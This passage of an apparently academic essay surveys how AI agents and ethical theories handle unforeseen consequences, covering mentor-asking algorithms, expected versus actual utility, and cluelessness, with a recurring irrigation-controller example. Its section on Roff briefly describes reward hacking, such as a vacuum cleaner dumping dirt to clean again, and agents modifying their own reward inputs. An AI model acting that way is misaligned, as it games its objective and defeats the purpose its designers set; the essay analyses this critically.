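Arora and colleagues propose "policy regret", which compares the learner's losses with those it would have had by following the alternative from the beginning. A learner that chooses y first with probability p then has an expected regret of about pT. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent. Such a guarantee is possible if the opponent forgets the learner's actions after a fixed number of steps, but this again assumes that the effects of a mistake wear off. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) likewise considers opponents that react only to a limited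 number of the learner's recent policies.

### Exploring until something goes wrong

Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will eventually be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it loses any real opportunity to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the actual environment brings nearly maximal reward for ever.

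The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has jumped off a roof a hundred times, with bad results. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far but gives maximal reward forever after the 101st jump. An agent that never jumped again would perform badly there, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. If each attempt at something has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred attempts and a 0.7 percent chance of surviving five hundred.

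Cohen and colleagues report that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although he knew he might be missing something wonderful. They similarly consider it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile. Such caution is prudent only if the danger is real.

### Asking a mentor

A mentor is a person or trusted policy that the agent can ask to choose an action for it. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent needs to ask only once if the mentor knows the way to Heaven. The harder task is learning when to ask, so that the agent stays safe without asking forever.

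Kosoy's agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the mentor. It acts alone only if, under every hypothesis it still takes seriously, the mentor might take the same action. If the mentor never enters a trap and always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent can learn to do better than the mentor, and both its average regret and the share of steps on which it asks questions go to zero as its discount factor approaches 1.

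Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use a list of hypotheses about the world. At each of T steps, their agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor for help. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it at every step. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and this total has to go to zero. A small average risk is not good enough, because a 99.9 percent chance of safety at each of 5,000 steps gives less than a 1 percent chance of safety overall. The agent never observes the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

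Their first result is that, in the worst case, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor for help at a fixed share of steps or becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of steps, T, grows. This holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose, for example, that each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and that this range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of up to 1 in 20,000. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so advice about one section is useless in the others.

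An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps learns about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. If half its guesses are wrong, it takes the risky action about 450,000 times, with an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class includes every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Rules of the form "flood if the salt content is below some level" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule would flood the saltier of two fields but not the other. In the example with 10,000 sections, the mentor's answers can form any combination, so the VC dimension grows without limit as the number of sections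 rises.

If the VC dimension is finite and the situations are random enough not to concentrate in a tiny region, both the total regret and the rate of questions go to zero. If an opponent can choose each situation exactly, the class must satisfy a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension. In both cases, the proof also needs an assumption about similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation:

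| risk of the mentor's action for x, taken in x − risk of the mentor's action for x′, taken in x | ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

Here L is a constant, and the vertical bars mean the size of the difference. If the mentor's advice for one situation is safe, it must be nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent can therefore act without asking in situations similar to those it has already asked about.

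### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can often avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues therefore extends the result to an agent that must earn reward in an environment with infinitely many states and no resets. Earlier guarantees of this kind, including Kosoy's, assumed a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about each one.

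Regret in the new result compares separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting state. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, so this definition counts the mistake.

The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. The figures below are for a million steps and situations described by a single number, and they leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

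The first reduction starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that receives the mentor's answer after every step and makes few errors. To reduce the number of questions, the new algorithm queries the mentor only at random steps, about 32,000 times in all, and learns only from those answers. It makes about 32 times as many errors as the original.

The second reduction makes those errors less dangerous. Before acting, the agent checks whether the mentor has already chosen the same action in a situation within 0.001 of the present one. If not, it asks the mentor and follows the answer. By local generalisation, each remaining error adds a risk of at most L times 0.001, so 32 errors add about 0.032 in total.

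The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that it must also earn nearly as much as the mentor. The agent can lose reward by choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, or because its earlier actions led it into worse states. The second kind of loss includes the effects of irreversible mistakes. But the total probability that the agent's path departs from the mentor's in this way is also about 0.032, and the agent can lose at most a million steps of reward if it does. The expected loss is therefore at most about 32,000, or 3 percent of the maximum reward.

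If describing a situation takes n numbers instead of one, the bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The exponent is always below 1, so average regret eventually goes to zero, but this can take an extremely long time.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Exponent | Average regret after a million steps | Steps until average regret falls to 0.01 |
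|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.03 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 0.10 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 0.53 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 0.93 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The highest possible average regret is 1, so with a hundred numbers the bound is almost uninformative for any realistic period. This is because the agent's questions have to cover so much space. With examples spaced 0.1 apart, ten are enough for a line of length 1, but a square needs a hundred and a ten-dimensional cube needs ten billion. Irreversibility does not make the exponent worse. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for a similar problem in which the agent can recover from every error. Plaut and colleagues also suggest that giving the agent examples at the start could improve the bounds considerably, and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

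### If there is nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier, for a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The policy works in familiar situations, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

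This limit on the rate of change, L, bounds how much the agent can lose by exploring. If L is 2, committing at a distance of 3 from a situation with a positive reward can lose at most 6. The agent therefore experiments only within a trusted region around what it knows, and stops wherever the evidence shows that committing is harmful. Its regret is sublinear when situations are drawn independently from any fixed distribution.

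Liaw and Plaut also prove that this caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always commits at the first step can have infinite expected regret. But caution fails if every situation is very unfamiliar. Committing might then earn a reward of 1 every time or cause an enormous loss, and the agent cannot find out which without committing, as in the Heaven or Hell problem.

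The method also works only if the agent can safely do nothing, as a farmer can by leaving a field unplanted for a season. Some tasks don't allow this once they have begun. A surgeon, for example, cannot safely stop halfway through an operation.

### Dangers that look familiar

All these methods depend on recognising unfamiliar situations. Suppose an agronomist tells the irrigation controller to flood one field, and the next field has the same slope, soil texture and rainfall but salty groundwater. If the controller's description of a field leaves out groundwater, it calculates a distance of zero between the two descriptions and floods the second field without asking, although the agronomist would have warned against doing so.

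This case violates local generalisation, so it is not a counterexample to the theorems. The two fields are at zero distance, so the same advice should be equally safe in both. Plaut and colleagues discuss a milder case, in which the risk of cancer rises abruptly for spots on an X-ray that are wider than 3 millimetres. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres are then similar in size but carry different risks, so a good description would place them far apart. The agent needs correct distances, but it doesn't need to know this description explicitly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

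The measure of distance must therefore reflect every variable that matters, including those nobody has thought of. Omitting a variable from it has the same effect as omitting one from an expected-utility maximiser's model. In the 2025 algorithm, the random questions do not prevent the first mistake caused by such an omission, because when the agent asks at random in a situation that seems familiar, it uses the answer to improve later choices but still takes the action it had already selected.

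### Mentors who do not foresee the harm

Now suppose the agronomist has never heard of salting and recommends flooding everywhere. The controller asks, follows the advice and ruins the soil. Its regret is zero because the mentor would have done the same, but the farm is 14.9 worse off than with drip irrigation. Regret measured against the mentor leaves out any harm that both the agent and the mentor would cause.

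In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee means little if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe. They argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. Kosoy's requirement that the mentor never enter a trap is stricter, and the agent cannot check in advance whether the mentor meets it.

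Cohen and colleagues note that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even if they would not recognise the danger. A farmer acting as mentor might use drip irrigation because his family always has, and know nothing about salt. He would choose drip if the controller asked him to pick a system, but he might not object if it proposed flooding. Asking mentors what they would do therefore offers some protection that asking for their approval does not, but only against harms that their habits already avoid.

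## Judging an agent by expected results instead of actual ones

The controller that copies its agronomist's mistake has zero regret. Under a more general standard, an action is right, or rational, if it had the highest expected utility given the agent's information, whatever its actual results. By this standard the original irrigation controller did nothing wrong either, although it had no mentor to copy. Unexpected utility does not affect the judgement. There are good arguments for this standard, but it may only exclude unforeseen consequences from the evaluation rather than solve the problem they pose.

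### Actual and probable consequences in ethics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines consequentialism as the view that whether an act is morally right depends only on its consequences, or on those of something related to it, such as a general rule. Utilitarianism is the version that measures consequences by happiness or well-being. Utilitarians have to decide whether the consequences that count are the actual ones or the ones the agent could expect.

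The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore judged actions by their actual consequences. Broad (1914) contrasted this with Bertrand Russell's theory, which takes probable consequences into account, and found Moore's simpler but more paradoxical at first sight. If an unforeseeable accident spoils a careful plan, Moore's theory implies that carrying out the plan was wrong. Moore made this easier to accept by allowing that a person can do the wrong thing without deserving blame.

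J. J. C. Smart keeps both ideas, calling an act "right" if it in fact produces the best results and "rational" if it is likely to do so on the agent's evidence, with each result weighted by its probability. In *Utilitarianism* (1973), he presents the theory as a criterion of rational choice, for occasions when someone has to think about what to do.

### A doctor and three drugs

Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, defends expected results with the case of a doctor who can prescribe one of three drugs. Drug B will cure her patient but has unpleasant side effects. One of the other two drugs, A and C, will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, gives the outcomes these utilities:

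| Choice | Possible utilities | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| Drug B | +75 | 75 |
| Drug C | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| No drug | −50 | −50 |

Prescribing B is wrong by Moore's standard, and the doctor knows this in advance because she knows that one of A and C would be better. Yet Jackson thinks we would be horrified if she prescribed anything else, even if the patient happened to recover. He concludes that people can't use the best actual results as a guide when they don't know which act would produce them.

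The case also counts against choosing whatever is most likely to be best. Feldman points out that B has no chance of being best, but the doctor should choose A only if she is more than 87.5 percent sure that it is the cure.

Someone who cares only about actual results still has good reason to want a doctor who reasons this way. Suppose a hundred patients have the disease, and which drug cures them varies at random from patient to patient. Prescribing A to all of them would kill about fifty, for a total utility of about 0, whereas prescribing B would bring 7,500. A single result can mislead, because a doctor who gambles on A does better than a careful one half the time. Over five patients, the gambling doctor does better only if all five recover, which happens about 3 percent of the time.

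### Rationality and omniscience

The widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) applies the same standard to machines. Russell and Norvig imagine a pedestrian who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées. There is no traffic, so he starts to cross, and a cargo door that fell off an airliner at 33,000 feet crushes him. They conclude that crossing was rational, because rationality concerns expected success given what the agent has perceived. A pedestrian with radar for detecting falling doors, or a steel cage strong enough to stop them, would be more successful but no more rational.

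*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in a later edition, defines a rational agent as one that selects the action it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given everything it has perceived and its built-in knowledge. The performance measure is the designer's criterion of success. The chapter does not require the agent to be omniscient, which would mean knowing the actual outcome of each action, because without a way to see the future, no engineer could design an agent that always does what turns out to be best.

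It also seems unfair to blame people for a result that nobody in their position could have foreseen, and blaming them would not help the next person to act differently. This matters when a court or a company has to decide who is responsible for an accident, but less for the irrigation controller itself, since nobody gains anything by blaming it.

### The harm that the verdict leaves in place

In Jackson's case, expected results are a good guide to actual ones because the doctor's probabilities are correct. Suppose instead that drug B stops the patient's heart a year later, an effect nobody has discovered, so its true utility is −100. The doctor's information hasn't changed, so prescribing B is still rational and the doctor is blameless, but any other choice would now be better on average. Prescribing B to a hundred patients would kill them all, for a total utility of −10,000, compared with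 about 0 for guessing between A and C and −5,000 for prescribing nothing.

This loss comes from model error, so it doesn't average out as chance does. Whether an agent judged by expected results is excused for the loss depends on which probabilities define the expectation. Feldman discusses a proposal by the philosophers Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies to weight outcomes by their objective chances, whether or not the agent knows those chances. There are therefore three ways to judge the irrigation controller's decision to flood the field. For the last row, suppose that good weather brings the flooded field's actual return to 70.

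| Judged by | Flooding | Drip | Flooding was |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller's own expectation | 100 | 80 | Right |
| The true expectation | 65.1 | 80 | Wrong |
| The actual result | 70 | 80 | Wrong |

The actual result depends too much on luck to be a fair test of the controller's choice. If the soil had ten wet winters before it failed, the return would be 97.7, and flooding would count as right by that standard. Judging the controller by the true expected return excuses it only for the weather, while judging it by the return it expected also excuses it for leaving salt out of its calculation.

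A designer choosing between controllers should therefore care most about the true expectation, but cannot calculate it from a faulty model. Oddie and Menzies recognise that agents rarely know the objective chances, so their decision rule averages over the agent's hypotheses about them. If none of those hypotheses includes salt, an agent following the rule will still choose flooding.

Designers also have reason to value success that doesn't come from rationality. In a city where doors often fell from the sky, they would give a robot pedestrian a steel cage, even though the cage wouldn't make it more rational. One could judge the engineer, instead of the controller, by expected results. An engineer who knew about salt and left it out made a mistake. If nobody knew, nobody was at fault, even though the field is still barren.

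Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, object that judging people by what they had reason to believe seems to absolve those with a poor model of the world. For example, a controller that assigns a 30 percent chance to salt and has a free, perfect soil test acts irrationally if it floods the field without testing, but a controller whose model has no variable for salt can do the same and count as rational.

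### Whether expected utility is easier to follow

Philosophers turned to expected utility partly because people can't follow a theory that requires information they lack. Feldman argues that people are no better able to follow a theory based on expected utility. To find the act with the best actual results, a person would need to know every available act, its consequences until the end of time, and the value of those consequences. To find the act with the highest expected utility, they would need to know every *possible* set of consequences for each act, and the value and probability of each set.

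Feldman imagines Jackson's doctor trying to do this. She must first list her options, and at least 24,000 drugs are available on prescription in the United States. Pairs of drugs add about 288 million more options. She must then list the possible outcomes of each option, where an outcome is a complete way the world might turn out. In Feldman's example, the patient takes aspirin, recovers and feels so much better that he and his wife conceive a child, who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. The doctor would have to assign a value and a probability to this outcome. Feldman thinks the doctor usually has no opinion about such numbers, and could not work them out even if her evidence determined them. The task would also take so long that her patient would die before she finished with the first drug.

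Defenders of expected utility often concede that people have to estimate it. Smart doubts that anyone can assign a numerical probability to the outbreak of a new war, and accepts that people will have to use imprecise methods or sometimes toss a penny. He also admits that utilitarianism will lack a secure theoretical basis until someone develops an adequate theory of objective probability. Feldman replies that a defender of actual utility can allow guesses and coin tosses just as easily. In his account, philosophers introduced expected utility to get around people's ignorance of actual results, and then found that people were just as ignorant of expected utilities.

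The reply is less convincing in Jackson's own case. Someone who guesses which act will actually be best would choose A or C, because B is certain not to be the best. Someone who roughly weighs the risks would choose B. The two theories therefore lead to different choices even for people who can only guess, and expected utility leads to the better one. Feldman is right, however, that switching to expected utility doesn't give the doctor any information she lacks. It helps her only with uncertainties she has already identified.

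A machine can follow the procedure exactly if its designers keep the lists of actions and outcomes short. The irrigation controller finishes at once because it has only two actions and a few outcomes to compare. The lists are this short because the model leaves out most of the world, including salt.

Feldman also denies that expected utility determines who deserves blame. He describes a drunken doctor who gives up on his calculations and hands over the first free sample in his drawer. The sample happens to have the highest expected utility, but the doctor still deserves blame. Another doctor checks his sums twice, but a burst of solar radiation affects his calculator, and he is blameless when he prescribes a drug with a lower expected utility. Judging people by what they *believe* about expected utility doesn't solve the problem, because it would excuse someone who carelessly considers a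 fraction of the possible outcomes and ignores the warnings of wise advisers.

### A duty to find out

One reply is that ignorance excuses only people who made a reasonable effort to find out. *Intelligent Agents* makes such effort part of rationality. A pedestrian who crosses a busy road without looking hasn't seen the approaching truck, but is still irrational, because crossing without looking is too risky and looking first improves expected performance. Similarly, a test that told Jackson's doctor whether A or C is the cure would raise her expected utility from 75 to 100.

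Unlike the pedestrian and the doctor, the original irrigation controller does not know what it is looking for, so it assigns no value to a soil test. Anyone who says it should have investigated anyway is judging an earlier decision, and the controller had no reason to investigate at that point either.

According to the same chapter, a rational agent must learn from experience so that it can correct faulty built-in knowledge. The sphex wasp fails to do this. It drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes inside to check that all is well, then comes out to drag the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches away during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions. A wasp that could learn would have evidence from the first attempt, but the irrigation controller would learn too late, because the soil is already ruined by the time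 a harvest fails.

A stricter approach is to judge people by what they ought to have believed. Feldman reports that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius suggested using the values a person would assign if she believed everything she should. An engineer who could have learned about salt by asking an agronomist would then have no excuse for leaving it out. Feldman objects that this makes the calculation even harder, because the doctor would have to know what a more responsible version of herself would think. The approach also excuses everyone for harms that no reasonable inquiry would have revealed.

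Card and Smith see some appeal in a moral duty to improve one's understanding of the world. But they point out that experimenting means accepting worse results now in exchange for later benefits, and someone has to decide how to balance the two. Reinforcement learning also usually needs a stable environment, a clear reward and a lot of data, and they expect most areas of public policy to lack these.

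### Separating the standard from the procedure

Another reply keeps actual results as the standard of rightness and uses expected utility only as a procedure for making decisions. Feldman attributes this position to the philosopher Mark Timmons, among others. A person who follows the procedure may still do the wrong thing, but doesn't deserve blame for it.

The procedure need not involve calculation. In Smart's example, someone who sees a person drowning jumps in without considering whether the person might be a dangerous criminal. Saving a drowning person is almost always right, and there is no time to think. Smart reports that Moore went further and argued, on utilitarian grounds, that people should never decide particular cases by weighing the consequences. Feldman's objection about impossible calculations therefore applies only to procedures that require such calculations.

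For designers, separating the two is better than redefining "right". The ruined field still counts as a failure, which gives engineers a reason to change the procedure that caused it. They can also compare procedures by their actual results over many trials. Those results include the effects of things nobody modelled, if the harm appears during the trials and someone measures it. Separating the two doesn't help them identify which procedure would prevent a harm that has never appeared.

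### Reinforcement learning as utilitarianism

In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) argues that the standard and the procedure are hard to separate. She compares reinforcement learning to hedonistic act utilitarianism, which requires each act to maximise pleasure. Reward replaces pleasure as a signal of what is good, and maximising it is both how the agent decides and what it is trying to achieve. Roff concludes that reinforcement learning inherits many of utilitarianism's difficulties, including harmful side effects and reward hacking.

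The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham held that push-pin, a simple game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Roff imagines a man who enjoys push-pin so much that he ignores his children. He does well measured by his own pleasure, and his behaviour is wrong only by some other standard. She sees reward hacking the same way, as behaviour that the instruction to maximise encourages. In a similar example from *Intelligent Agents*, designers measure a vacuum cleaner's performance by how much dirt it cleans up, so it can rationally dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again.

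Roff makes the same comparison for agents that interfere with their own reward. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give its users the best possible feelings, and argued that a life connected to it would not be worth living. A pure pleasure-maximiser would connect itself anyway. Roff is therefore not surprised by Ring and Orseau's conclusion that reinforcement learning agents would modify their own inputs if they could.

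The comparison is loose. Utilitarians count everyone's happiness, whereas the irrigation controller counts only one farm's harvests. Roff acknowledges that human utilitarians have moral feelings and education to guide them, while the learning agent has only its reward. But this difference makes the agent more likely to cause harm, and judging it by its own expectations would not reveal the problem. For example, a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt gets exactly the reward it expected, so its unexpected utility is zero.

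Earlier editions of *Artificial Intelligence* assumed that designers supply the system's objective. According to its preface, the fourth edition allows the system to be uncertain about what people want, so the system has to learn this and behave sensibly in the meantime. A controller would have a reason to ask before drying up the neighbours' wells if it was unsure whether its owners cared about them, but not if its list of possible objectives left out the wells.

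### Looking back from each possible outcome

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed "hypothetical retrospection", a way of choosing that considers each possible result separately. People imagine themselves at the end of each possible course of events and consider whether they could still defend their decision. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a procedure for machines.

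Hansson gives the example of choosing between an apple and a coin toss that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads and nothing on tails. The method recommends the coin, because even someone who loses the toss can defend the decision by pointing to the good chance of something far better, which taking the apple would have given up. Similar reasoning supports drug B in Jackson's case. A doctor who prescribed B could defend missing a complete cure, but could not easily have defended the risk of prescribing A if the patient had died from it.

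Kolker and colleagues prefer this method partly because it doesn't require a single scale for all outcomes. A holiday is worth more than an apple, but it is hard to say how many apples a holiday is worth. Their system can treat some outcomes as immeasurably more important than others and include rules that forbid certain acts.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to sequences of actions. For each outcome, the system builds an argument that the decision leading to it was acceptable. The argument fails if a different decision has an outcome that avoids a moral violation found in the first outcome, and if the original decision also made such a violation more probable. The system selects the action least likely to lead to an outcome whose argument fails.

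One test of the method involves Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 60 percent chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery, so his chance of surviving is 16 percent. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60 percent chance that both survive, a 15 percent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 percent chance that only Carla dies, and a 10 percent chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, stealing at once has an expected utility of −5, compared with −8.4 for waiting both hours. A rule against theft would favour waiting, and the system can take both views into account.

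Comparing probabilities this way again excludes unforeseen harm, because a bad outcome counts against a decision only if the violation was foreseeable. The 2023 system also takes its list of possible outcomes as given. If nobody has added salted soil to the list, the system never reassesses the decision to flood in light of a barren field, and flooding remains defensible given every outcome listed.

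Hansson's instructions for drawing up the list are more helpful. He advises searching for the most probable developments that would be hardest to defend morally. An engineer who imagined a barren field and asked what could have caused it might think of salt before installing the system.

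## Assuming that unforeseen consequences cancel out

However carefully an engineer lists the possible outcomes, she will miss some. She might assume that the unforeseen effects of the two irrigation systems cancel out, because she has no reason to expect worse ones from flooding than from drip irrigation. If she is right, the controller can compare the systems by their foreseen effects alone.

### What has to be zero

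The value of flooding minus the value of drip irrigation equals

f + u

where f is the difference that the controller foresees, 100 − 80 = 20, and u is the unforeseen difference, which is flooding's unexpected utility minus drip's. On average, flooding therefore leads by 20 + E[u]. The controller can drop the second term without changing the total only if E[u] is zero. Getting the ranking right takes less, because flooding stays ahead as long as E[u] is above −20.

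The value of E[u] depends on whose probabilities define the average. Under the controller's own probabilities it is zero, because the controller already expects 100 from flooding and 80 from drip. The same is true of any model, however bad, so the zero is no defence of this one. Under the true probabilities, E[u] is −34.9, the loss from salt. The engineer must argue that someone who knows the model is incomplete, but not what is missing, should expect the omissions to favour neither system.

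### Why actual effects do not cancel

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. James Lenman argued in 2000 that consequentialism fails as a moral theory because nobody can predict the long-term consequences of an act. Participants in this debate usually give distant effects the same weight as near ones.

If distant effects were tiny, not knowing about them would do no harm. Smart thought they were tiny, like the furthest ripples on a pond after someone drops in a stone. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) finds this implausible. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which sperm fertilises an egg, and so which child a couple has. Everything that child does is then partly a consequence of the help, and so are the lives of the child's descendants.

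Greaves also rejects the idea that these effects will nearly balance in fact. Suppose that each one independently adds or subtracts 1, with equal probability. After n effects, the total is on average about √(2n/π) away from zero, which is 8 for a hundred effects, 80 for ten thousand and 798 for a million. Most of the effects cancel, but the average remainder grows with the number of effects. If a million of them follow from the choice of irrigation system, flooding's foreseen advantage of 20 gives it only a 50.8 percent chance of turning out better.

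Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident about which of two acts will actually have the better consequences. But the amounts that unforeseen consequences add to or subtract from flooding's lead average zero, so its expected lead is still 20. The cancelling argument therefore has to be about expected value.

### The argument from symmetry

Shelly Kagan gave a short version of the argument in *Normative Ethics* (1998). Any act has a small chance of leading to an unforeseen disaster and a small chance of leading to something unforeseen and wonderful. If there is no reason to expect either, the two possibilities cancel out.

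Greaves spells out the step from ignorance to zero. Take two possible distant effects, one of them better than the other by x. Perhaps flooding would lead to the better one and drip to the worse, or perhaps it is the other way round. The first possibility adds x to flooding's lead and the second subtracts x. If both have the same probability, p, their contribution is

p · x − p · x = 0

and the same holds for every other pair of effects. Greaves calls cases of this kind simple cluelessness.

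Her argument also answers Feldman's complaint that nobody can list everything that might follow from each of a doctor's options. The doctor needs only the difference between two options' expected values, and effects that are equally likely under either option don't change that difference.

The equal probabilities come from the principle of indifference. According to this principle, someone who has no more reason to believe one possibility than another should give both the same probability. For instance, a person who knows only that someone is about to toss a coin should give heads a probability of one half.

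### Different divisions, different answers

Lenman objects that the principle of indifference is false. Without it, the engineer has no grounds for saying that the two probabilities are equal. She knows only that she has no reason to call either one larger.

The principle also gives contradictory probabilities if people apply it without restriction. In Greaves's example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover is a single colour. The probability of red is 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 1/5 if you divide them into five colours.

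The engineer has the same problem. Suppose she thinks that flooding has one hidden effect on the soil, worth either +60 or −60. If she divides the possibilities into "better" and "worse" and gives them equal probabilities, E[u] is zero. Without learning anything new about the farm, she could instead split "worse" into damage to the soil's chemistry and damage to its structure. If she then gives each of the three possibilities a probability of one third, E[u] is (60 − 60 − 60) / 3 = −20, which eliminates flooding's lead.

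With continuous quantities, it may not even be clear which division is natural. Suppose the engineer learns only that flooding wears out the soil in 8 to 40 seasons. If she treats every lifetime in that range as equally likely, flooding is worth about 88 and she should install it. She could just as well describe the damage as a rate, with the soil losing between a fortieth and an eighth of its life each season. If she treats every rate as equally likely, short lifetimes get more weight, flooding is worth about 77, and drip irrigation is the better choice.

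Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, concedes that philosophers cannot defend the principle independently, but argues that all practical reasoning depends on it, so giving it up would mean giving up rationality in general as well as consequentialism. This is a good reply to the claim that only consequentialists have a problem, but it doesn't settle which division of the possibilities an engineer should use.

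Greaves replies that the contradictions refute only an unrestricted principle. Doctors rely on a restricted one whenever they interpret medical trials, because the statistics usually start from a "flat" prior that favours no hypothesis. She admits that nobody knows how to state the right restriction, but she thinks some cases are clear without it. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an exactly matching and equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does, whereas the colours on the bookshelf have no such symmetry.

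*Consequentialism and cluelessness* makes a weaker claim that doesn't need such a principle. If an act is estimated to save one life, it is reasonable to keep that estimate until someone gives a compelling reason to revise it. This answers baseless speculation about dictators, but the standard is so low that the original irrigation controller also meets it, since it has no reason to revise its estimate of 100 for flooding.

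### Conflicting reasons

Greaves thinks that indifference fails in cases of what she calls complex cluelessness. In these cases, people have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act will tend to be much better than those of another, and some reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them. "Unforeseeable" has a looser meaning here than for salt, since people can imagine and argue about these consequences.

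Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bed nets. Evaluators rank it highly because the nets prevent the deaths of young children, at a cost of about $4,500 per life according to figures from the evaluator GiveWell cited in *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019). But saving children also affects population size. More of them survive, though parents who expect their children to live may have fewer. Mogensen cites studies in which lower birth rates fully offset the lives saved and others in which they do so only partly.

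Even if researchers settled that question, they would still have to decide whether a larger population is good. More people put more strain on the natural world, but larger populations have also produced more inventions. Greaves thinks such side effects may well add up to far more than the benefit to the children themselves.

The arguments that the world has too many people rest on different evidence from the arguments that it has too few, so the two sets of arguments are not symmetrical. Greaves adds that no remotely plausible principle requires equal probabilities whenever the arguments on a question are inconclusive.

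Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. At the least, whether a case is simple or complex depends on what a person knows. An engineer who has never heard of salting may see the unknown effects of flooding and drip irrigation as perfectly symmetrical. Once an agronomist explains salting to her, she has a specific reason to worry about flooding.

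### A lead of 20 that settles nothing

If the evidence doesn't support any particular probability, a person could use a set of probabilities instead. Philosophers call these sets imprecise credences, a credence being a degree of belief. In *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, Benétreau-Dupin (2014) uses them to answer John Norton's objection that a single probability cannot distinguish neutral evidence from evidence against a hypothesis. For example, someone who spreads belief evenly over ten explanations of a bad harvest gives each a probability of 0.1, but strong evidence against one of them could also give it a probability of 0.1.

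Now suppose that flooding's foreseen lead is still 20, but the engineers have conflicting reasons about its other effects. It might bring in fertile silt and refill the groundwater, or it might wash out nutrients and spread root disease. They cannot say how to weigh these effects, and the probabilities they consider defensible put E[u] anywhere from −50 to +50.

| E[u] | Flooding's total lead | Better system |
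|---|---|---|
| −50 | −30 | Drip |
| −20 | 0 | Neither |
| 0 | 20 | Flooding |
| +50 | 70 | Flooding |

Flooding is better under some of these probabilities and worse under others, so the engineers cannot rank the two systems by expected utility. Flooding is better in 70 percent of the range, but that figure matters only if every value in the range is equally likely, which is the principle of indifference again.

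Being unable to rank two options is different from finding them equal. If the systems were exactly equal, a subsidy worth 5 to the farm would make flooding the better choice. But the subsidy only moves flooding's total lead from between −30 and 70 to between −25 and 75, so the engineers still cannot rank the systems. They could rank flooding higher only if the subsidy were worth more than 30. *Should you go with your best guess?* makes a similar point about acts that affect the distant future: people may have no reason to consider them good, bad or precisely neutral in expectation.

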